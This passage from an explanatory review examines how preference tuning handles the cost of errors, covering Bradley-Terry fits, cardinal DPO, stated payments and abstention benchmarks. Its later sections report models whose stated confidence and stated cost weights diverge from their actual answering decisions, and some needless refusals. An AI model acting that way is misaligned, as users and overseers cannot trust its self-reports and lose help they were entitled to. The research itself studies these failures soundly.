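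In practice, Khorasani and colleagues estimate a relative noise scale for each prompt from features shared across prompts, and they limit every scale to between one half and two. In tests on 800 prompts with an eight-billion-parameter model, the model tuned this way beat ordinary DPO 65% of the time, compared with 57% for a version with a constant scale. Allowing for uneven noise seems to improve preference tuning, but a reward model picked the winners, so the result is not evidence about costs. They also caution that the fitted scale may reflect difficulty, unclear instructions or model error as well as rater noise.

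### When raters' errors don't fit the formula

The calculations so far assume that raters' errors follow the logistic function. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what training recovers when they don't. The average log loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of KL divergences, which measure how far the model's choice probability for each pair is from the raters' actual one. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. If some set of scores reproduces all the choice probabilities, training on enough data finds those probabilities for every pair that raters compared. Otherwise, it finds the scores that minimize the weighted average, and these depend on which pairs the developers collected.

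Suppose raters always know which advice is cheaper but click the wrong button 10% of the time, whatever the stakes. At a 10% chance that the client must file, the expected costs are again 100 dollars for the specialist, 270 for "file" and 970 for "do not file". The cheaper option wins 90% of the comparisons in all three pairs. No Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce this, because two gaps of 2.2 would have to add up to another gap of 2.2. The best fit, with equally many comparisons of each pair, is:

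| Pair | Difference in expected cost | Raters choose the cheaper option | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist and "file" | 170 dollars | 90% | 1.6 |
| "File" and "do not file" | 700 dollars | 90% | 1.6 |
| Specialist and "do not file" | 870 dollars | 90% | 3.3 |

The fitted model treats a 170-dollar difference and a 700-dollar difference as equal. If the developers collect ten times as many comparisons of the specialist with "do not file", the two smaller gaps fall to about 1.2, although no rater has changed their mind. With this kind of noise, the choices contain no information about the size of the dollar differences, even though the fitted gaps look like measurements.

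Even a perfect fit wouldn't prove that the gaps between scores measure value. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly whenever the winning and losing answers to a prompt come independently from two fixed sources. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the winners to its frequency among the losers.

Developers can create pairwise preference data without asking anybody, by taking the winners from a strong model and the losers from a weak one. Suppose the strong model advises "file" 90% of the time and the weak one 30% of the time. The gap in favour of "file" is then ln(0.9 / 0.3) − ln(0.1 / 0.7), or about 3.0. This gap depends only on how often each model advises "file", so it would be the same if a missed filing cost 5 dollars.

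Pukdee and colleagues find that learning from limited data depends on how large the true gaps are and how well the comparisons connect the answers to one another. They tested the effect of gap size in a small simulation with 16 items by replacing the true scores with evenly spaced ranks, which kept the order but discarded the sizes of the gaps. The trained models then ordered the items more accurately, especially when comparisons were scarce. Developers commonly judge a reward model by how often it ranks answers correctly, and discarding the gap sizes may improve the model by that measure.

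Preference data for language models normally lack the comparisons needed to relate scores across prompts. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that scores are comparable, up to a common shift, only if a chain of comparisons links all the items. Kaufmann and colleagues apply this to reward models: if raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem with a piece of code. Raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, so no chain links an answer about spelling to an answer about tax. Their scores are linked only through features the two answers share in the reward model.

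### A check against stated payments

Whitfill and Slocum tested how well reward gaps learned from choices match the amounts people say they would pay. They trained one model on choices with DPO and another on stated payments with a version of DPO that fits the reward gap to the payment by squared error. On comparisons held back from training, the payment-trained model's error in predicting payments was 55.92% lower than the choice-trained model's. If choice frequencies had conveyed the strength of people's preferences, the two models should have done about equally well.

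The test favours the payment-trained model, since it was trained to minimise the same error that Whitfill and Slocum used to compare the two models. A model trained on choices could rank the improvements roughly correctly by importance and still do badly, for instance because its gaps were too compressed. A difference in units is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the payments to have the same spread as Bradley-Terry gaps. The payments were hypothetical and came from five people, with only one person's figure for each training comparison. The result is decent evidence that choices are a poor substitute for asking about amounts, but it doesn't show that the stated amounts match what an error would actually cost.

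Whitfill and Slocum also report that the payments cluster more tightly and have thinner tails than a logistic distribution would, and they take this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. This argument is weaker because the model assumes logistic noise around the gap for each pair, but nothing about how the gaps vary from one pair to the next. Testing the noise would require many judgements of the same pair.

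## Which comparisons would reveal what a mistake costs?

Pairwise choices can reveal relative costs if raters compare the right things. Suppose a rater knows what each mistake in the filing example costs, and sees the same client several times with a different stated chance that the law requires filing. At 10% the rater chooses "file", and at 1% "do not file". A rater who minimises expected cost switches at the decision threshold, 3%, and solving the threshold formula for the cost ratio gives

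c_FN / c_FP = (1 − p) / p = 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32.

Each answer is a preference with no amount attached, but together the answers give the cost ratio. If the two costs were swapped, the rater would switch at 97%, so the labels would no longer be identical. If the questions start at 50% and each one halves the remaining range, seven answers from a consistent rater are enough to place the switching point between 2.3% and 3.1%, and the ratio between 31 and 42.

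Medical researchers use the same relation. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. For him, a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to language models' triage decisions in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*.

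Switching points also avoid the main difficulty with choice frequencies, which is that nobody knows the raters' noise scale in dollars. Here is how often raters would choose "file" at two different noise scales, if their errors follow the logistic function:

| Stated chance that filing is required | Average saving from "file" | Choose "file", noise scale 700 dollars | Choose "file", noise scale 70 dollars |
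|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −200 dollars | 43% | 5% |
| 3% | 0 dollars | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 200 dollars | 57% | 95% |
| 10% | 700 dollars | 73% | practically all |

Both groups split evenly at 3%. Noisier raters don't move this switching point, but they make it harder to locate, because it takes about 190 comparisons to tell a 57% split from an even one. Raters with a systematic bias would move it, for example by recommending filing whenever they feel unsure.

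### Choices between lotteries

At each stated probability, the rater is choosing between two lotteries. In cash, "file" costs 300 dollars for certain, while "do not file" costs 10,000 dollars with probability p and otherwise nothing. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about people whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions. The person can rank any two lotteries, the rankings don't run in circles, no preference is infinitely strong, and a preference between two lotteries stays the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Each outcome then has a number, its utility, such that the person always picks the lottery with the higher expected utility. The choices determine these utilities up to scale and origin, which are also what differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

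In the filing example, we can set the utility of paying nothing to 0 and of paying the penalty to −1. A switch at 3% then means that paying 300 dollars has a utility of −0.03. Filing needlessly loses 0.03 units of utility and failing to file when legally required loses 0.97, again a ratio of about 32.

Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for reward functions. If raters choose between lotteries over complete histories of an agent's behaviour, and always prefer the higher expected total reward, their choices determine the total reward of every history that can occur, up to a common multiplier and a constant. Inferring rewards this way doesn't require knowing the form and level of noise, as it does with noisy comparisons, because the stated probabilities can be used to measure the relative sizes of differences in reward.

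*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example that shows why raters must compare lotteries instead of their outcomes. An agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a risky one that wins or loses with equal probability. Losing is worth −10. If winning is worth 11, the risky action has an expected value of 0.5 and is better than the safe one. If winning is worth 9, its expected value is −0.5 and the safe action is better. A rater who compares outcomes prefers winning to safety and safety to losing in both cases, so the two datasets are identical. A rater who compares the actions before knowing the result picks the risky one in the first case and the safe one in the second.

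Collecting feedback after the outcome corrects raters who were wrong about what would happen, but it also replaces the lottery with a single result. A rater who learns that a particular client didn't have to file will prefer "do not file", even though "file" was the better advice when the chance of having to file was 10%. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or how well it turned out, and that training or the design of the rating interface affects which they judge. Developers who want cost ratios would therefore have to tell raters the probabilities and ask them to judge the decision.

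They would also need the tuned model to use the result. Training on these comparisons could teach a reward model to switch its preference at a probability of 3% when the prompt states the probability. Clients rarely state one, so the model would usually have to estimate it first.

### From a ratio to dollars

If a missed filing costs about 32 times as much as a needless one, the two losses could be 9,700 and 300 dollars, or 97 and 3 dollars. Knowing one amount determines the other, and another pairwise choice can supply it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that filing is required, and the rater compares "file" with hiring a specialist who is always right, at varying fees. The rater prefers the specialist until the fee passes 270 dollars, which is therefore the expected cost of "file". Since filing is needless with probability 0.9, a needless filing must cost 270 / 0.9 = 300 dollars, and a missed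 filing about 32 times as much.

The scale also has to be the same on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a developer's preferences over whole models determine the value of each answer up to one multiplier shared by all prompts, plus a constant for each prompt that makes no difference. Switching points collected only on tax questions don't show how a tax error compares with a misspelling. Raters could compare the two directly by choosing between a certain misspelling and a small chance of a missed filing. But at costs of 3 and 9,700 dollars, they would switch when that chance reached about 0.03%. Few people have an intuition for a probability that small, so it's easier to express both errors in money.

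All these conversions assume that a person minds each dollar of loss equally. Take a client with 12,000 dollars in savings who values money by its logarithm, so that each halving of the savings hurts equally. That client is indifferent between paying 300 dollars for certain and risking the 10,000-dollar penalty when

p = ln(12,000 / 11,700) / ln(12,000 / 2,000), or about 1.4%.

Multiplying the implied ratio of about 70 to 1 by 300 dollars would put the cost of a missed filing at about 21,000 dollars, more than twice the actual loss. That figure may still be the better guide to what this client should do, since losing most of one's savings is worse than paying 32 small fees, but it measures utility rather than money.

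### Asking experts for the trade-off

Experts can answer such questions, though not very consistently. Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, asked 200 general practitioners in England how many urgent referrals of patients without cancer they would accept to find one cancer. The median answer was 33. If a doctor is indifferent about referring at that point, the implied referral threshold is 1 in 34, or 2.9%, close to the official 3%. But 17% of the doctors would accept 90 or more, which implies a threshold of about 1.1% or lower. Answers also clustered at 20, 50 and the top of the scale, which suggests that many doctors were expressing a rough attitude instead of calculating.

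The doctors had earlier said how likely they were to refer nine fictional patients. The number of false alarms they would accept did not predict those decisions. They also rated how bad each error was on separate scales from 0 to 100, and those who saw a larger difference between a missed cancer and a needless referral were slightly more likely to refer. Kostopoulou and colleagues suggest that exact numbers don't match how doctors prefer to think. The choice of cases may also partly explain the result. None of the nine patients had a risk between 2% and 5%, so any referral threshold in that range, equivalent to accepting 19 to 49 false alarms per cancer, would lead to the same nine decisions. The severity ratings still can't replace a cost ratio, because 100 on such a scale need not mean twice as bad as 50.

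Answers can vary enormously when people are free to name any number. *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?* asked physicians how many hospital patients they would treat preventively to avoid one blood clot. The researchers excluded two answers, 2,000 and one million, because they distorted the results. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* describes the standard gamble, the usual lottery-based alternative in medicine, as slow, mentally demanding and liable to give biased estimates.

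Choice experiments give people a more familiar task. In *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, people choose between hypothetical screening tests that differ in their false positives, false negatives, overdiagnosis and cancer deaths. Their choices show how much of one error they would accept to avoid another. A developer would need something similar, in which people compare two advisers by the mistakes they make instead of two answers by how they read. If each option also had a price, the choices would show how much people would pay to avoid each error.

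Recent work with experts usually doesn't go this far. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* describes a decision-support system built from the choices of intensive-care doctors in Amsterdam, who decided whether to continue or withdraw life-sustaining treatment in constructed cases. Unless such cases state the probability of each outcome, a choice combines the doctor's belief about what will happen with their view of how bad it would be. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), two radiologists and a radiology resident graded the clinical severity of wrong answers from language models, but the grades were used only to describe the errors. Researchers who need a cost ratio often assume one. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) counts a false negative as five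 times as costly as a false positive in three of its four studies, which gives a threshold of about 17%. It presents the resulting recommendations as examples of how conclusions depend on the trade-off.

### Paying for the better answer

Whitfill and Slocum showed raters two answers to the same prompt and asked for the most they would pay to get the better one. At any higher price, the rater should prefer to keep the money and take the worse answer. The pairs came from a public chatbot arena and a dataset published by Anthropic. The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains more than 25,000 such judgments. Raters reported that stating an amount took only about 6–10% longer than marking a preference.

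The amounts look sensible in Whitfill and Slocum's examples. A rater assigned 6.34 to replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper answer about data structures, and 0.13 to replacing a chatty but accurate explanation of "nuclear family" with a more formal one.

Training then finds scores that minimise the sum, over all comparisons, of

[r(better answer) − r(worse answer) − w]²,

where w is the stated payment. Cardinal DPO, their version of DPO, fits the gaps between DPO's scores to the payments in the same way. The log loss always rewards a wider gap, whereas the squared error has a finite target. If a client would pay 700 dollars to hear "file" instead of "do not file", the loss is zero when the gap is exactly 700. Costly errors also pull harder. When all gaps start at 0, every comparison exerts the same pull under the log loss, but under the squared error the pull is proportional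 to w. A 700-dollar improvement therefore starts with 233 times the pull of a 3-dollar one.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximising the average of these scores selects the developer's favourite feasible model, given accurate payments for every prompt and pair of answers. The impossibility result for purely ordinal data no longer applies. A developer who loses $9,700 from the tax error now has a different dataset from one who loses that amount from the misspelling.

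They tested the approach in three experiments. The first used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could judge each model as a whole. Training could choose any mixture of the two models, and it succeeded if it put more weight on the one the rater preferred overall. Cardinal DPO succeeded in 90.27% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83.29%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where cardinal DPO was right 91.67% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.33%. The advantage comes from a net 28 cases, but it is statistically significant, and these are the cases where the size of a preference should matter. The benchmark was a rater's overall judgement, so the experiment did not measure anybody's actual loss.

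In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the human rater. Cardinal DPO received the exact difference between two answers' scores, while ordinary DPO received only their ranking. With a seven-billion-parameter model, cardinal DPO reached a 50% higher average reward. It did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after more than 14,000, and its lead was largest on the comparisons with the largest score differences. This is good evidence that training can use amounts when they are correct. We can learn little from it about amounts that people supply, because the simulated amounts contained no error and the same reward model judged the result.

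The third experiment used the stated payments from CardinalPrefs. Whitfill and Slocum measured how often each tuned model favoured the answer that the rater preferred, on comparisons held back from training:

| Share of comparisons where the model favours the preferred answer | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons, equal weight | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
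| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Cardinal DPO was no better than ordinary DPO at picking winners overall, but it did better where raters had named larger amounts. The third row is a useful check because its weights came from a language model instead of the raters' payments. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, cardinal DPO won 5.9% of its contests against GPT-4, and ordinary DPO won 3.8%.

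These are modest gains from a weak starting point, since a coin toss would score 50% on the first row. They also depend heavily on β. At β = 0.01, the payment-weighted figures were 75.6% for cardinal DPO and 47.2% for ordinary DPO; at β = 0.25, they were 28.2% and 22.8%. Cardinal DPO scored higher on this measure at all three settings, but Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for this experiment, so there is little reason to trust the exact sizes of the gains.

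The method should produce this loss on style. Suppose the gaps are measured in dollars, β is $100, and the starting model is equally likely to give a good or a bad answer. After tuning, the model would almost never give the wrong advice to a client who definitely has to file. On a misspelling that costs $3, the odds of the right spelling would rise only from 1 to 1.03, so the model would still get it wrong 49% of the time. A developer who cares only about expected cost should accept that, but one who also needs to please readers may not.

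### Stated payments and real losses

For some of the figures in CardinalPrefs, raters set the value of a reference improvement to 1 and stated the others relative to it, rather than in dollars. Whitfill and Slocum also rescale the payments before training, so a dataset in which every mistake cost ten times as much would give the same targets. The 3% threshold doesn't depend on the overall scale of the costs, but whether a specialist's 100-dollar fee is worth paying does.

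Nobody had to pay the amounts, either. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, in which Murphy, Allen and colleagues compared hypothetical and actual payments across 28 studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was only 1.35, though a few extreme cases pulled the mean up to 2.60. Overstating every amount by the same factor would not change the ratio of two costs, but Murphy and colleagues found that the bias grows with the amount. Their simplest model predicts almost no overstatement at 10 dollars and a factor of two at 32.50 dollars. Someone who states these two amounts appears to value one improvement 3.25 times as much as the other, but the real payments would differ by a factor of about 1.6. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019), who pooled 77 studies in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer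 goods*, also found a larger bias for more valuable products. The highest average hypothetical value in Murphy and colleagues' data was 301 dollars, so a loss of 9,700 is far outside the range they studied.

Economists use a bidding rule under which people do best by stating the most they would actually pay. In *PRISM-X* (2026), which asks people to value subscriptions to AI assistants, a participant names a maximum price and then learns the price. Someone who bids 8 dollars when the price is 3 pays 3, and someone who bids 3 when the price is 4 buys nothing. The bid decides whether the person buys but not what they pay, so they gain nothing by bidding less than their true maximum. The rule works only if the purchase is real. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) uses it for AI-generated text, with bids of up to 15 dollars, and cautions that the bids are best read as hypothetical or only weakly incentivised.

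To apply the rule to bad advice, researchers would have to make the bad outcome real too. Kang and Camerer (2013) did this with unpleasant food in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*. Twenty-seven people bid up to $4 to avoid eating things like pigs' feet, first hypothetically and then knowing they might have to eat them. The average bid rose from $1.63 to $1.92, so people had understated what they would pay to avoid something bad, even though they usually overstate what they would pay for something good. Kang and Camerer think people fail to imagine how strong their disgust will be, and they leave open whether the result extends to less visceral choices, such as buying an extended warranty. A tax penalty is more like the warranty than the pigs' feet, so it's unclear whether people would overstate or understate what they would pay to avoid costly advice.

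The most serious problem is that the rater and the client are different people. CardinalPrefs records what an answer is worth to someone who is paid by the hour to read it. A rater with no tax return at stake might pay $5 for better filing advice, while the client stands to lose $9,700. Even the client's own willingness to pay can be the wrong measure when the loss is something other than money, as when bad advice harms a patient, because the patient has given something up. Rotteveel et al., writing about health care, cite a meta-analysis by Tunçel and Hammitt in which people demanded about 3.3 times as much to give something up as they would pay to obtain it.

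Developers could instead ask raters to estimate the client's loss. A rater can look up a tax penalty, but the developer could have entered that number in the cost table without collecting any comparisons. Asking raters is more useful for harms with no standard dollar figure, such as a late cancer diagnosis, but the doctors' answers varied most for those harms.

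## Do tuned models act as if they know what a mistake costs?

Pairwise comparisons could encode the costs of errors if developers collected the right ones, but the usual datasets leave those costs out. Tuned models may still have learned something about costs from pretraining, which includes a lot of text about tax penalties, lawsuits and missed diagnoses. A user can also state the cost of an error in the prompt. Only tests can show how much this information affects the model's advice.

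Suppose a client has a 10% chance of having to file. A model may correctly give the penalty as 10,000 dollars when the client asks, and may even warn that a missed filing is the more expensive mistake. This doesn't help the client if the model then advises "do not file" because that advice is probably correct. To act on the cost, the model also needs to compare the probability that the client has to file with the decision threshold.

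A bad recommendation doesn't show which step in the model's reasoning failed. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of emergencies in up to 52% of patients. The model may have misjudged the illness, misjudged the cost of missing an emergency, or judged both correctly but failed to combine them in its recommendation.

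### When the prompt states the price

The simplest tests state the penalty for an error in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to infer it. A common scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. A wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining gives up 1 point if the model would have been right, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above λ / (1 + λ). That threshold is 50% at λ = 1, 89% at λ = 8 and 99% at λ = 100.

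*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on multiple-choice questions. It varied the points for correct and wrong answers and always scored a refusal as 0. In the most extreme setting, a correct answer scored 0 and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never score higher than refusing. Yet the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also refused some questions in the opposite setting, where a wrong answer lost no points.

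The models could handle the arithmetic. When Wu and colleagues replaced the science questions with a plain gamble that had the same payoffs, refusals in the extreme setting rose to between 93% and 99%. The difficulty appeared when a model had to answer a question, judge its own answer and weigh the payoffs all at once. Splitting the work into three separate prompts, one for each of these steps, helped a good deal. These are the average scores per question across the six models, with 1 point for a correct answer and −8 for a wrong one:

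| | Medical exam questions | General knowledge questions | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt does not mention the penalty | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Prompt states the penalty | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Three separate prompts | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |
| Refusing every question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stating the penalty in the prompt made little difference. Listing the three steps in a single prompt did not consistently improve scores, and on two of the three sets, even using separate prompts for the steps scored worse than refusing every question. Two models built for extended reasoning followed the same pattern on GPQA: o3-mini scored −1.74 when the prompt stated the penalty and −0.52 with separate prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 scored −1.41 and −0.23. When the penalty was small, separate prompts lowered scores slightly because the models still refused questions on which even a random guess had a positive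 expected score.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models act on the confidence they state. In their test, RiskEval, they asked ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, for an answer and a confidence level, and set penalties for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100. The questions came from GPQA, a set of school mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard questions from many disciplines. The models' abstention rates and stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose.

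GPT-5 nano is the clearest case of a model whose decisions don't reflect the penalty for a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, its average stated confidence was 51%. Answering at those penalties is justified only when confidence is at least 91%, so by its own estimate it should have abstained on most questions. Its choices to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence only 19% of the time.

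Rewording the prompt barely changed the models' behaviour. The original prompt asked for "your best answer" while also offering the option to abstain, which might have explained the behaviour, so Wang and colleagues tried a second prompt that told the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough. When the researchers applied the threshold themselves to the models' stated confidence, all ten models scored better on Humanity's Last Exam, which shows that the confidence levels held some usable information.

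Wang and colleagues conclude that models often know they may be wrong but don't act on it, which overstates what the models know on the hardest questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, stated confidence differed from accuracy by 47 to 85 percentage points on average, depending on the model. With penalties of 10 or more, every model still scored below zero after the researchers applied the confidence threshold for that penalty. The models' confidence was inflated and they also failed to use it, and making them use it would not have corrected the inflation.

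*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports a third test of this kind, which ran 11 models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and GPQA, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for a wrong answer. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. A model that never abstains and errs on 10% of questions averages 0.8 points per question at a penalty of 1, but −1.6 at 25 and −9.1 at 100. Models trained for reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, did no better than the others and were sometimes among the least responsive to the penalty.

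Not every study finds such flat behaviour, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reviews several exceptions. Kalai and colleagues gave four frontier models a stated threshold, and all four abstained more as it rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% each still scored below a policy of always abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues also found that large models responded to a threshold in the prompt, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Together with the needless refusals that Wu and colleagues saw, this result makes a general tendency to guess a poor explanation of the models' behaviour. They abstain too little when errors are expensive and too much when errors are cheap, as one would expect if the cost of an error influenced them only weakly.

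Moon's own experiment helps to explain why studies report such different levels of abstention. It covers 12 versions of small open models, with three to eight billion parameters, on 500 factual questions. Some prompts stated a threshold and others didn't, and some included a line restricting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The average abstention rates were:

| | No threshold stated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
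|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding one line changed the abstention rate by about 70 percentage points at each threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it slightly decreased it in both rows. Other wordings of the rule at the 75% threshold gave rates between 9% and 35%, and a line that permitted abstention without stating a threshold gave 55%. The near-zero rates in the earlier tests may therefore be due in large part to phrasing. The change in abstention across thresholds is better evidence of whether models account for the cost of a mistake, and in Moon's data abstention hardly changes under either wording.

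With the extra line, abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise. But in four other open models with abstention rates between 38% and 66%, the higher threshold raised abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Moon also told each model how likely its answer was to be correct, so the model didn't have to judge this itself. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But on ordinary questions with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. As with the gambles of Wu and colleagues, the ability to weigh a stated probability against the stakes didn't carry over to the models' own answers.

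### When the model has to supply the price

People who ask for advice rarely state a penalty, so a useful adviser has to judge the stakes from the question. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, test this with 15,000 questions from fields such as medicine, law and coding. Half have a correct answer. The other half have none, for example because they rest on a false premise, and the right response is to decline or to ask for clarification. Each response earns or loses points as follows:

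| | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong or unfounded answer | −L | −L |
| Refusal | −2 | 1 |

L is the cost of an error on that particular question. The charge of 2 for a needless refusal stands for the trouble of getting help elsewhere, much like the specialist's fee in the filing example. If a question has an answer and the model's answer is correct with probability p, it should answer when p − (1 − p)L is at least −2, which gives

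p ≥ (L − 2) / (1 + L).

At the benchmark's median cost, L = 2, this threshold is 0, so even a wild guess is better than a refusal on any answerable question with that cost or less. The threshold is 51% at the average cost of 5.1 and 97% at the highest cost of 104.7.

Lei and colleagues obtained these costs from comparisons. They showed language models four questions at a time and asked on which one a wrong answer would do the most harm, and on which the least, to an ordinary adult who relied on it. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices, which gave each question a severity score s, and then set

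L = 2 × exp(s − median score).

This makes the ratio of two costs equal to the odds that judges call one error worse than the other. If 97% of judges consider error A worse than error B, A's cost is set at about 32 times B's. As with reward gaps, the ratio measures how consistently judges choose, so pairs of errors with very different losses could get similar ratios. The researchers also chose the factor of 2, based on findings that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains.

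As a check, 25 graduate students judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way. Their ranking correlated at 0.71 with the language models' combined ranking. The agreement also held among questions from the same source, so it doesn't merely reflect a shared view that medicine is more serious than trivia. Because the correlation compares ranks, it supports the order of the costs but not their ratios. It is also some of the best evidence that tuned models can rank errors by severity when asked.

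Their behaviour when answering follows this knowledge much less closely. Lei and colleagues tested 20 models, all with a hint that refusing was allowed and without extended reasoning. Their summary score, UtilityAUC, averages a model's points over a range of limits on how many of its responses count, with refusals in place of the rest, and rescales the result so that 0 is the worst possible and 1 the best. Four of the models scored as follows:

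| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Refused unanswerable questions | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than GPT-5's, but its utility was 0.005 lower because it also answered many more questions that had no answer. That difference is too small to call GPT-5 the better adviser, but it does mean that the extra accuracy brought no gain in utility.

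Comparing results by subject gives more direct evidence about costs. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Gemini 3.6 Flash in fields where errors are cheap, but its readiness to answer led to larger losses in fields where they are expensive. But UtilityAUC doesn't isolate sensitivity to cost. Half of the benchmark's questions are unanswerable, and a model that misses a false premise loses points whether or not it takes the cost of errors into account. A cleaner test would take questions on which a model is equally confident and check whether it refuses more often as L rises.

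Lei and colleagues tried extended reasoning with four models. It raised accuracy but also made all four answer more often. At the highest setting, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 61% to 77%, while its refusal rate on unanswerable ones fell from 79% to 63%. Its UtilityAUC rose by 0.03. MiMo V2.5's UtilityAUC fell by almost 0.06, and the other two models' scores barely changed.

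Lei and colleagues also told four models to assess the possible harm before answering. This raised UtilityAUC over no extra instruction by 0.14 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.10 for MiMo V2.5, but by only 0.01 for GPT-5.6 Luna and less than 0.01 for Qwen3.7 Plus. Telling the models that they could refuse worked better than the harm instruction for every model except DeepSeek V4 Flash. Luna and Qwen3.7 Plus gained little from the harm instruction even though both had helped rank the severity of errors across thousands of questions when the researchers built the benchmark.

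### What a model's choices imply about costs

A model's decisions imply a cost ratio, just as a rater's switching point does. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to compare models' decisions with their stated priorities.

They used four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. For each patient, they asked a model for the probability of the condition and, separately, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The expected costs of diagnosing and ruling out have the same form as those of "file" and "do not file", and deferring has a fixed cost.

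They assumed that the probability of each decision is proportional to the exponential of its negative expected cost, and found the three costs that best fit the model's decisions. This extends the logistic choice model behind Bradley-Terry to three options and, as with Bradley-Terry, the choices reveal only the ratios of costs, not their absolute amounts.

The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. When asked directly how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, they often gave a higher ratio than their decisions implied. The first two columns below show how often each model's decisions matched the best choice under the costs it reported and under the costs inferred from its decisions. The last two show how often they matched under the inferred costs after the researchers added information to the prompt and re-estimated the costs.

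| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its choices | Prompt includes the model's own probability | Prompt includes a set of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% | 77% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% | 77% |

So a model's statement to a client about how much weight it gives a missed filing may be a poor description of its advice. The second column looks better than it is because the models deferred almost every time in some of these problems. Constant deferral is easy to fit but reveals little about how a model weighs a missed case against a false alarm.

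Including a probability in the prompt made all four models more consistent. GPT-5's decisions with high reasoning all fit a single set of costs when the prompt repeated the probability it had given earlier. This is strong evidence that it can combine probabilities and costs consistently. But those costs may not be the ones a patient or doctor would choose, since Yamin and colleagues inferred them from the same decisions. The implied costs also changed when the prompt included the probability. The models deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly, although the patients and the consequences were the same.

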